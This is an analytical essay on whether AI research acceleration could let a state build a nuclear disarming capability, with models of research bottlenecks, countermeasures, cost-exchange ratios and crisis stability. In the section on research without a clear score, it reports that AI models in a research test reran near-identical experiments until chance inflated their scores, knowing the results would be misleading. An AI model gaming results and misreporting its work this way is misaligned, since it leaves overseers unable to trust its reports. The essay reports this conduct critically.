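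Speeding up work on any part other than the slowest may save no time. If the attacker could buy a finished system for tracking mobile launchers tomorrow, it would still wait 17 years for the complete system, because submarine tracking takes longest. If AI sped up only the research on submarine tracking, missile defence would become the slowest part, and the programme would take 14 years.

### Amdahl's law

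A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the gain from speeding up only some of the work:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (share AI cannot speed up + share it can ÷ how many times faster AI does it)

Suppose 60 percent of a programme's time is intellectual work, the rest is physical work, and AI does the intellectual work ten times faster. The whole programme then runs about 2.2 times faster, because 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) is about 2.2. A ten-year programme would take 4.6 years, including four years of physical work. Even if AI did the intellectual work instantly, those four years would remain, so the programme could run at most 2.5 times faster.

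| Intellectual share of the time | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

In the 60 percent example, physical work grows from 40 percent of the original schedule to 87 percent of the shortened one. AI companies may be seeing the same effect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that hard-to-automate tasks could limit progress there as those tasks take up more of researchers' work. Once physical work fills this much of the schedule, an attacker gains more from faster tests and factories than from better AI. Doubling the speed of the physical work would cut the programme from 4.6 years to 2.6, while infinitely fast AI would cut it only to 4.

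Amdahl's law assumes that the programme's mix of work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. A note by Thomas Kwa, published in July by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discusses Anthropic's figure that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. If coding had been half of their job and each piece of research had needed a fixed amount of code, their output of code could at most have doubled. The eightfold rise suggests that they found uses for the extra code, such as trying out more ideas.

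In a standard economic model that allows for this substitution, the gain in research is the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. The gain is more than two times in all of Kwa's models, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A weapons programme could make a similar trade by running more simulations and fewer physical tests, if the simulations were accurate enough.

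### A century of progress in a decade

Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, which are due to serve until late this century. Before the last of them deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected it to reach by the time the class retired.

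This is an illustration, and the paper avoids predicting dates. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did some of the work instantly, a whole field could advance ten times as fast only if sea trials, sensor construction and everything else that AI does not speed up account for no more than a tenth of the time the work takes now. A century of progress also would not guarantee any particular detection range. Extending a magnetic detector's range from 6 to 30 kilometres would still take 125 times the sensitivity.

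Pruet had made a related argument with two colleagues at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes defence planning as relying on two clocks. One measures how fast a state develops its own defences, and the other how fast science gives its adversaries new options. Planners have assumed that the two keep roughly in step, and the paper argues that AI will make them diverge.

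Its evidence is a set of advances that came decades ahead of the previous trend. Predictions of the hardest protein structures improved from about 14 to 32 percent accuracy between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, they would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. The AI weather model FourCastNet runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. AI also found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken researchers about 160 years at their earlier rate of about 2,500 a year.

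These examples show that analysts can badly underestimate the pace of research, but in all three a computer could do most of the work. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, but nobody has a comparable archive of recordings of a rival's quietest submarines. The compounds were predictions, and someone would still have to make and test a material before putting it into a sensor or a missile.

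Generous and colleagues expect the largest change in problems that need expert knowledge but have answers that are easy to check. They estimate that a team of half a dozen mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code. AI can generate and test a thousand such ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, an approach they call "scientific strip-mining". At those prices, an AI attempt could be worth making even if it were a million times less likely to succeed than the team's.

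The attack on the HAWK signature scheme fits this description well. The paper also lists new ways to identify undersea vehicles as easy to check, which is only partly true. Software can test a new method on old recordings with very little effort, but checking it against a submarine that has changed its routine or propeller requires going to sea.

An attacker that needs new submarines, missiles or warheads must also wait years for them. Generous and colleagues warn the United States, for example, that its first Columbia-class submarine will take 11 years to build, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take about ten. Threats that use equipment the attacker already has could arrive much sooner, for instance if better software found launchers in images that its satellites already collect.

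### Pimpale's two to five years

Pimpale estimates that a state could acquire a disarming capability two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. He sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038, when he expects AI to do most programming and routine office work. He doesn't specify how large the lead must be, because that depends on the technology. An analyst who uses his estimate therefore needs a separate forecast of when the lead would become sufficient.

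The argument for such a short period is that much of aerospace work happens at a desk. Pimpale cites a 2021 index that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. His forecast does not depend on progress in robotics. At the two launch companies whose accounts he examined, research and overheads make up 49 to 69 percent of spending. If these companies' time were divided in the same way, and AI made research and overhead work ten times faster, the work as a whole would run 1.8 to 2.6 times faster.

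This overstates AI's effect by counting all research spending, which includes propellant, test facilities and hardware, but understates it by excluding all other costs, which include some engineers' work on manufacturing and quality. Spending is also a poor measure of time. A company can pay a thousand engineers to work in parallel, but a test that takes a year delays the programme by a year however little it costs.

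Factories are a bigger obstacle. They would have to complete 55 interceptors a day to produce Pimpale's 100,000 orbiting interceptors in five years, or 137 a day to do it in two. Production usually starts slowly. If factories made 1,000 interceptors in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would need more than six and a half years to make 100,000. If output quadrupled every year, they would need just over four. Neither figure includes time for design or testing.

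The attacker would then have to launch the interceptors into orbit. At a tonne each, they would fill 1,000 flights of a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes. Launching them all would take about four flights a week for five years, or ten a week for two, not counting flights for the radar satellites the attacker needed to find submarines and mobile launchers.

Secrecy makes these problems worse. Pimpale compares a covert build-up, which gives the rival less reason to prepare, with a public one, which might persuade the rival to give in without a war. A covert programme might pass off weapons in orbit as a data centre, but it would have to hide or give up any test that a rival could recognise. It also could not run an open competition among a dozen companies like the one the United States has run for Golden Dome's interceptors.

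Armed forces also have to learn to use the technology they receive. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military can absorb it.

Polaris, which went from approval to first patrol in just under four years, is the best historical support for Pimpale's estimate. But a single submarine was enough to begin deterring the Soviet Union, whereas a disarming strike needs nearly its whole force in place from the start.

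Faster research alone would not bring the invented programme within Pimpale's range. If AI made research ten times faster, and the attacker also halved both the time for testing, production and deployment and the final two years of connecting the parts, the total would fall from 17 years to 6.1. An attacker could finish sooner if it had already begun building its satellites and interceptors for other purposes, as the United States has. Such a state could conceivably finish in five years, but two years would leave almost no time to find and fix mistakes.

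### How much AI has sped up AI research

The best measurements of AI's effect on research come from AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. Its main result was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

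Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Amdahl's law may explain why the pace of work only doubled. If AI made people 12 times as fast at about half of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish all of it about 1.8 times as fast. The staff may also have overestimated the benefit, and they had not had that model for the whole year.

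Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautions the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

AI research is close to the best case for acceleration, since its experiments run on computers and many return a score within hours or days. If the pace only doubled there, AI of the same quality should do less to speed up a weapons programme that depends on flight tests and sea trials. But METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, so the speedup could grow beyond a doubling.

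Faster AI progress could also let a weapons programme start to benefit sooner. Pimpale's dates assume AI keeps improving at roughly the pace of the past few years. If the progress he expects between 2026 and 2035 came 1.9 times as fast, it would be complete by around 2031. His scenario could then begin several years earlier, even if the factories took just as long.

Smaller measurements also suggest that AI's help is large but uneven. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compared two models on one software task, so it does not estimate the total benefit of AI.

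*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. If success varies this much within one company's software work, it will probably vary at least as much between designing a satellite and making an underwater drone quieter.

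### Research without a clear score

AI does much worse when it has to choose its own direction. In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recently published human method they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, or 35 percent on a generous assessment, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that already knew of the method also fell short, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them.

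The models also misreported their results. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, even though records of their reasoning include statements that this would inflate the results. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all the work, although they also call recent progress exceptionally fast.

Checking takes much longer when it means building something. Suppose AI proposes 100 sensor designs, of which five would work, and reports success for 90 percent of the good designs and 20 percent of the bad ones. It would recommend about 23 designs, and fewer than one in five of those would work. A software team could test 23 candidate programs in a few days, but a navy might need several years of sea trials to test 23 sensors. Unreliable reports would therefore delay a weapons programme much more than an AI company.

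AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a less structured test, in which researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The reviewing authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents' failure to change course would be just as serious in a long weapons programme.

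Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Weapons research involves both kinds of task. Improvements to an antenna are easy to score in a simulation, but a wrong decision about whether to keep funding laser satellites or switch to underwater drones might not become obvious for years.

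### When tests are physical

A weapon's success can also be easy to judge but slow to test. An interceptor either hits its target or misses, but each attempt needs a rocket, a target and a test range. To be 95 percent confident that an interceptor works at least 90 percent of the time, a state would need 29 successful tests in a row. The United States has tested its main defence against intercontinental missiles 20 times since 1999. At that rate, 29 tests would take almost 40 years.

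Kapoor and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They argue that analysis should continue after finding such a bottleneck, because people may be able to speed up the trials too. Similarly, if AI made interceptors cheap enough to test every month, 29 tests would take less than two and a half years. But each major design change would restart the count, so a state that used AI to keep improving its interceptor would also keep delaying proof that it worked.

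Simulations could replace some of these tests, and the speed of FourCastNet suggests how quickly they could run. They are most reliable when engineers can compare them with real results under similar conditions. An attacker can collect such results for its own rockets, but it can collect data on a rival's submarines only as fast as the rival sends them to sea. If the rival keeps four submarines at sea and each patrol lasts three months, the attacker can practise on 16 patrols a year. To be 95 percent confident that it could follow a submarine through 99 percent of patrols, it would need 299 successes in a row, which would take almost 19 years.

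## How do the defender's countermeasures change the requirement?

The defender can change its forces throughout the attacker's programme. An attacker's navy might spend 19 years proving it could follow the defender's submarines, and by then the defender might have replaced them. An analyst therefore has to compare the attacker's future systems with the forces the defender will have at that time, which may be harder to destroy than its present ones.

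### The vulnerability window

The vulnerability window is the time between the attacker fielding a disarming capability and the defender fielding an answer:

window = (date the defender notices the programme + time it needs to respond) − date the attacker fields the capability

Suppose the defender notices the attacker developing a system in year 1 and needs six years to field a countermeasure, while the attacker fields the system in year 4. The countermeasure is ready in year 7, so the defender is vulnerable for three years. If the countermeasure takes only two years, it is ready in year 3, before the attacker's system, and there is no period of vulnerability.

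If the analyst thinks response times of two and six years are equally likely, the average is four years, which gives a window of one year. But neither response time would produce a one-year window, so the analyst should report both outcomes instead of the average.

Noticing an advance late can harm the defender as much as responding slowly. If the attacker only improves its software for analysing data it already collects, the defender might not notice until year 6, and even a two-year response would then leave a four-year window. Missile defence would be much harder to miss. Pimpale expects it to take three to five years to build and thinks the attacker could hardly hide it, so the defender could spend most of that time preparing.

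A disarming strike needs several capabilities at once, so the overall window opens only when the last of them is ready. The window closes as soon as the defender can adequately counter any one of them, unless the attacker has a substitute. The dates in this table are invented.

| Attacker's capability | Attacker fields it | Defender fields an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking mobile launchers | Year 3 | Year 5 |
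| Tracking submarines | Year 6 | Year 10 |
| Missile defence | Year 7 | Year 9 |

Each capability has a window of at least two years, but the three windows are never all open at once. The launchers are safe again in year 5, before the attacker can track submarines. If the defender's countermeasure to launcher tracking were delayed until year 8, all three capabilities would work at the same time for one year, from year 7 to year 8.

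The US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War gave the United States a temporary advantage in only one part of the requirement. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green links this success to the Soviet Union being slow to make its submarines quieter and change how it used them. Winter-Levy says the advantage was never enough for a disarming strike.

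*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines a more dangerous case in which the United States acquired a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, the technology arrived in stages, and the Soviet Union had time to diversify its forces.

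### What the defender can do, and how quickly

The table gives rough judgements of the main responses.

| Response | Cost | Time needed | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher alert and dispersal | Low at first, higher if sustained | Hours to days | Accidents and mistaken launches |
| Decoys and covered roads | Low | Weeks to months | The rival may see preparations for war |
| More warheads and launchers | High | Years | An arms race |
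| Better protected submarines | High | Years | Clashes between patrols |
| Quieter submarines | Very high | A decade or more | Less money for quicker responses |
| New delivery systems | Moderate to high | Years | An arms race, and weapons that are harder to control |
| Arms control | Little money, but possibly large concessions | Years, if the attacker agrees | Cheating |

The defender's quickest responses tend to be the most dangerous. Winter-Levy warns that accidents become more likely if the defender drives mobile launchers faster, communicates less with crews, or lets more junior officers order a launch. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites that track its launchers, which would open gaps in coverage but be highly provocative.

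Building more weapons is slower, but states have done it before. Pimpale thinks even a state without advanced AI could do it, and notes that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its stockpile in the 1980s in response to American work on missile defence. China's stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020. The effect on the attacker depends on where the defender puts the new warheads. If the defender adds 100 warheads to missiles in existing silos, the number of silos the attacker must destroy stays the same. If it puts them in 100 new silos, an attacker that aims three warheads at each silo needs 300 more warheads.

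A new class of submarine takes too long to build if the defender is vulnerable for only a few years. The defender could respond faster by sending more of its existing submarines to sea, or by using its own underwater sensors to protect the waters where they patrol. Either step would make it harder for an attacker to destroy every submarine.

New delivery systems help most when they do not share the weaknesses of the old ones. Generous and colleagues write that the United States has developed many weapons it chose not to deploy, and that these would not fail in the same ways as its present deterrent. They recommend preparing a wide variety of options, though they accept that this could start an arms race. Pimpale sees less value in Russia's Poseidon torpedo, which can reach only coastal targets. He thinks an attacker able to find missile submarines could also find Poseidon, and could protect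 its own ports with sonar and ordinary torpedoes. But the attacker would have to build that protection along every valuable stretch of coast.

As a last resort, a defender could threaten to detonate nuclear weapons on its own territory and spread radioactive fallout to the attacking country. Missile defences could not stop this. Pimpale estimates that the fallout would kill between tens of thousands and millions of people in the attacking country. The defender's own people would suffer far more, so the threat might be hard to believe and even harder to get approved at home.

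A defender can also try to delay the attacker. According to Pimpale, a combination of cyberattacks on the leading state's AI development might slow it by several months. A six-month delay would shorten a three-year window to two and a half years. The delay would help the defender much less once the attacker had used its AI to design the weapons and started building them.

A treaty could delay the attacker for longer by capping satellites or interceptors, but the leading state would want something in return. Pimpale expects it to bargain from the advantage it will have later, so the terms would look harsh and get worse the longer the weaker state waited. He suggests the leading state could deposit advanced missile designs or AI models, which the weaker state would receive if the leader cheated. The deposit would deter cheating only if the weaker state could quickly turn the designs or models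 into usable forces. If that took six years, a leader that had secretly prepared a strike might accept the penalty.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio, an idea from Cold War debates about missile defence, measures who can afford to keep going. For a disarming strike it is:

ratio = what the attacker must spend to cancel the defender's next weapon ÷ what that weapon costs the defender

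A ratio above one favours the defender. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is ten. He argues that a large AI lead could cut the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, which would lower the ratio to 0.1. But he forecasts that AI could make military hardware in general ten times cheaper, which would only bring the ratio down to one.

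The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives much less favourable figures for interceptors in orbit. Leaving them out would cut its estimated cost of a national missile defence from $1.191 trillion to $448 billion, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* and Defense One (2026). The interceptors therefore account for about $743 billion, or roughly $74 billion for each of the ten missiles they could engage at once.

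The number of interceptors needed in orbit grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together from one area. The next table shows what one extra missile in such a salvo would cost the attacker if the missile and its launcher cost the defender $100 million. That figure is invented, but it is more realistic than $1 million.

| Assumptions | Extra interceptors needed | Cost to the attacker | Ratio |
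|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's number and cost | 780 | $74 billion | 740 |
| CBO's number, Pimpale's cost | 780 | $156 million | 1.6 |
| Pimpale's number and cost | 10,000 | $2 billion | 20 |

The defender has the advantage in every row, even though Pimpale's costs assume a lot of help from AI. But these figures leave out the first strike. If the attacker destroys 90 percent of the missiles before launch, the defender must spend $1 billion on ten more missiles for one more to survive on average. All three ratios then fall by a factor of ten. The attacker gains the advantage if it needs only 780 interceptors and can buy them at Pimpale's price, but not under the other two sets of assumptions.

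Upkeep also favours the defender, whose silo-based missiles can stay in service for decades. If interceptors in low orbit lasted five years, a constellation of 100,000 would need 20,000 replacements a year, which would cost $4 billion even at Pimpale's price.

Pimpale's argument is stronger for interceptors on the ground. CBO's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* estimated that 40 more American interceptors and their silos would cost about $5 billion, or $125 million each. Firing four at one object would cost $500 million. Pimpale expects an interceptor to cost about $3 million with AI's help, not counting the silo, and to carry tens of small kill vehicles. If it carried 20, aiming four kill vehicles at one object would cost $600,000. The defender cannot easily make nuclear warheads lighter to fit more on each missile, so the attacker could plausibly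 afford to keep up as the defender adds warheads.

However, a decoy balloon may be lighter and cheaper than a kill vehicle. Cheap interceptors would therefore reverse the ratio for warheads but not necessarily for decoys, unless the attacker also found a reliable way to tell decoys from warheads.

### When hiding is cheaper than finding

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case rests mainly on the defender hiding its forces. Many of the responses they describe need no advanced technology, so a defender could adopt them even if its rival's AI were far better.

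The cost-exchange ratio is harder to calculate for hiding than for missile defence because the attacker's cost of finding targets does not rise steadily with their number. Each interceptor can stop only one warhead, but a sensor that recognises one decoy truck may recognise every truck of the same design. Suppose the attacker spends $2 billion on a sensor that exposes all the defender's decoys, which cost $1 million each. If the defender built 400, the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's is five, which favours the defender. If it built 4,000, the ratio is 0.5. The defender does better with several designs than with thousands of copies of one, and better still if it keeps some designs hidden until a crisis.

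AI also needs examples to learn from. Winter-Levy notes that the defender can keep data about its missile decoys secret, or alter its missile tests to mislead anyone recording them. He cites Edward Geist's argument that some of the attacker's problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is unsure he would go that far.

For submarines in the open ocean, the evidence favours Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who are supported by Sanchez's finding that AI offers only evolutionary gains in detection. Their conclusion is less certain for mobile launchers, which are easier to detect, and a new sensor could expose many decoys at once. An attacker already knows where silos are, so a state that relies on them has to build more, launch before the attacker's warheads land, or get enough surviving warheads past the attacker's interceptors.

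### Defenders with and without their own AI

An attacker can answer each countermeasure with one of its own. Suppose the attacker needs one year to defeat each countermeasure, and the defender then needs two years to field the next. The defender is vulnerable for two years in every three:

share of time vulnerable = defender's response time ÷ (defender's response time + attacker's response time)

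If AI halves both times, the share stays at two-thirds, but each window lasts one year instead of two. If AI halves only the attacker's time, the windows still last two years and the share rises to 80 percent. A defender with good AI benefits even if it never catches up, because a shorter window gives the attacker less time to check that everything works and decide to strike.

China could be such a defender. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse, partly because China has more industrial capacity. That is short compared with the years it takes to build interceptors. But the lead could grow if the leading state's AI sped up AI development and that state's companies became better at keeping secrets.

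Russia has no comparable AI industry. Pimpale expects the Russian military to use open models that are several years behind, rather than depend on another country's closed models. That may exaggerate the gap, since Generous and colleagues observed in November 2025 that open models were not far behind those of the leading companies. Russia would still have trouble getting enough chips to run open models, and AI would not fix the industrial problems that have delayed its Sarmat missile.

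But Russia begins with more protection than China. It has more mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and more missile submarines, and it can build decoys and cover roads without advanced AI. China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from its launchers, so a surprise attack in the next few years might be more dangerous for China than for Russia. In a contest lasting decades, Russia looks more vulnerable, because it would have to keep finding new countermeasures with weaker industry and worse AI.

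### Simulating the contest

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) simulates a related contest, in which states try to build their first nuclear weapons without inspectors or intelligence agencies noticing. Its Relative Advantage Index is the level of concealment technology minus the level of detection technology.

Concealment starts at 20 points and follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons:

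concealment after t years = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−growth rate × t))

Detection starts at 50 and rises in steps, by five points in year 3 and four in year 7, because governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis. The model turns the gap between concealment and detection into a chance of detection, which never falls below 10 percent. This chance changes steeply around a gap of zero, almost like a switch. With 0.05 secret attempts expected each year, undetected attempts accumulate at about 0.045 a year once concealment is ahead.

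| AI progress (growth rate) | Concealment moves ahead | Undetected attempts expected in ten years | With larger, earlier detection upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (0.23) | Year 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive (0.33) | Year 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative (1.19) | Year 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The larger upgrades add 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. They keep detection ahead of concealment for the whole decade if AI progress is limited, but if progress is transformative, they delay the point when concealment overtakes detection by only about four months. If a large advantage also led more states to try, the figure under transformative progress would rise to 1.44, or 0.90 with the upgrades.

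Allison and Herzog find that when concealment improves very fast, bringing an upgrade forward by two years is worth more than doubling its size. In the transformative case, their equations imply that doubling the year 3 upgrade would achieve almost nothing, because concealment is already far ahead by then. Making the original upgrade in year 1 would at least delay that lead by nearly two months.

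An analyst could use the same method for a disarming strike, but would have to swap the roles. Allison and Herzog assume that AI helps the hiders steadily, while the searchers have to wait for governments to act. In a disarming strike, the searcher is the state with the AI lead, so detection might improve smoothly while the defender's countermeasures arrive in steps.

The attacker must also meet a much higher standard than inspectors, who can expose a secret programme by detecting it once. It has to find every submarine and launcher at the same time. If the model's 10 percent minimum became each submarine's chance of staying hidden, the attacker would have at most a 66 percent chance of finding all four boats, however good its technology.

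The starting levels, the ceiling and the sizes of the upgrades are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast. A model of a disarming strike could replace some of the points with measurable quantities, such as a sensor's range or the time between satellite passes. It would need separate curves for submarines, mobile launchers and missile defence, because a lead in one area would not give the attacker a lead in the others. Allison and Herzog could check their rate of secret attempts against a few known cases since 1991, but there is no record of attempted disarming strikes from which to estimate a similar rate.

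## Can an incomplete or suspected capability upset stability?

A partial disarming capability can make war more likely even if countermeasures keep the attacker from completing it. Second-strike stability depends on whether a strike would work, what each leader could gain or lose, and what each fears will happen if they wait.

### When striking looks better than waiting

Suppose a strike succeeds if it keeps retaliation below the retaliation threshold. The leader gains G from success and loses L from failure, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the chance of success is p, striking is better than doing nothing only if:

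p × G − (1 − p) × L > 0

Rearranging this gives the chance of success that the leader needs:

p > L ÷ (G + L)

If the loss from failure is 99 times the gain from success, the strike needs a better than 99 percent chance of success.

But waiting may not be safe. Suppose the leader thinks there is a chance r that the rival will attack first and cause the same loss L. Waiting is then worth −r × L, and the condition becomes:

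p > (1 − r) × L ÷ (G + L)

If r is 20 percent, the threshold falls from 99 percent to about 79 percent, even though the attacker's sensors and missiles have not improved.

| Loss from failure, compared with gain from success | Threshold if waiting is safe | If the risk of attack is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| 99 times | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 95% | 80% |

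For a leader who expects no attack, the acceptable chance of failure drops from one in 100 to one in 1,000 between the last two rows, but at a 20 percent risk of attack, the two thresholds are almost the same.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, asked the question the other way round: how likely must an enemy attack seem before a leader would rather strike first? Ellsberg called the answer the critical risk:

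critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) ÷ (value of no war − value if the enemy strikes first)

This formula also covers strikes that would not disarm the enemy. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that supporters of damage limitation see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing 20. Suppose a country would lose two cities if it struck first and 20 if its enemy did, and that the harm is proportional to the number of cities lost. The critical risk is then 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percent. A leader who thought an attack more likely than that would prefer to strike first, even knowing that some retaliation was certain.

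According to Winter-Levy, most academics think the rival's surviving weapons would do so much damage that this difference matters little. If they are right, striking first is nearly as bad as being struck first, and the critical risk is close to 100 percent. How much a partial capability threatens stability therefore depends heavily on which view a leader holds.

### Reciprocal fear

Each leader's estimate of the risk of attack depends on what the other leader seems to fear. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether a small chance of war could grow as each side reacts to the other's fear. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

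Schelling gave each side a known chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. He expected the two sides' fears to multiply, but in his model either both sides hold back or both attack, and their fears do not grow steadily.

In his example, each side scores 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack. If both sides are equally likely to attack by mistake, these scores imply that they hold back when that likelihood is below 50 percent and attack when it is higher.

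A better first strike would lower this tipping point. If one side's score for a successful surprise attack rose from 0.5 to 0.9, that side would prefer to attack once the chance of a mistaken attack passed 17 percent. Its rival, expecting this, would do better to attack as well. One side's improvement could therefore lead both to attack, even though both would still prefer peace.

Ellsberg discusses a proposal from his own time to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to American retaliation. But they would have made an American first strike more effective, giving Soviet leaders more reason to fear one and to strike before it came. AI that could find most, but not all, of a rival's mobile launchers might have a similar effect, because it would improve its owner's first strike without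 making its owner's forces harder to destroy.

### Capabilities that nobody can fully test

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think doubt would hold leaders back. Lalwani imagines advisers telling the US president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to believe that the system had overcome every Chinese countermeasure, which no rehearsal could prove. Cyberattacks are also hard to rehearse. Winter-Levy points out that testing malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a strike, while a simulated network can be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system.

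In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon, who shares these doubts, thinks reciprocal fear in an intense crisis is a greater danger than a planned strike. The threshold formula supports him. Suppose an AI system puts the chance of success at 99.5 percent, but the president thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the system is badly wrong and the real figure is 50 percent. The president's own estimate is then about 95 percent:

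0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 94.55%

This falls short of the 99 percent needed in peacetime but is far above the 79 percent needed in a crisis with a 20 percent risk of attack. In this example, doubt would stop restraining the president once the risk of attack passed about 4.5 percent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is therefore much stronger for a surprise attack in peacetime than for a crisis.

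### Coercion without a strike

A state might benefit from a partial capability without using it. Winter-Levy describes a nuclear crisis as a contest over which side will accept a higher risk of war. Schelling compares such a crisis to standing on a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm, where neither side knows exactly when it will slip.

Suppose two states each value a disputed territory at 5 and their losses in a nuclear war at 100. Each would accept up to about a 5 percent risk of war to get the territory. If one state could halve its losses, it would accept about 9 percent, and a rival that knew this might back down first. Supporters of damage limitation similarly argue that a rival's belief in the capability makes American threats more credible.

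An advantage gives leverage only if the rival knows about it, so a hidden improvement in intelligence analysis would not frighten the rival. But publicising the improvement would give the rival a reason to fix the weakness, so the leverage might last only until the weakness is fixed.

During the Cold War, the strategist Herman Kahn made the related argument that a stronger American first-strike capability would deter the Soviet Union from serious provocations short of an all-out attack. Ellsberg rejected this policy, noting that, in the case of the missiles in Europe, it would conflict with the more basic aim of deterring an all-out Soviet attack.

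North Korea is the usual evidence that superiority does not enable a state to coerce its rivals. Fearon writes that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, yet this has given it no noticeable ability to make North Korea stop its nuclear programme. Winter-Levy adds that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The case is weaker evidence about the effects of a disarming capability, because North Korea could also do great damage to Seoul with conventional missiles.

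Fearon argues more generally that the side with more at stake can accept more risk. If the weaker state valued the territory at 20 instead of 5, it would accept about a 17 percent risk of war, more than the stronger state's 9 percent. Coercion therefore looks more plausible over minor issues than over a government's survival.

### A defender that feels vulnerable

A defender may react long before its rival completes a capability. In another chapter of the same collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close a rival really is to the technology. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns there that a state may feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

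Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether faster AI development would help. Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals' AI can do, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. For nuclear forces, Kreps's argument depends on transparency, because a fast advance that the defender could not observe would leave it uncertain and short of time to respond.

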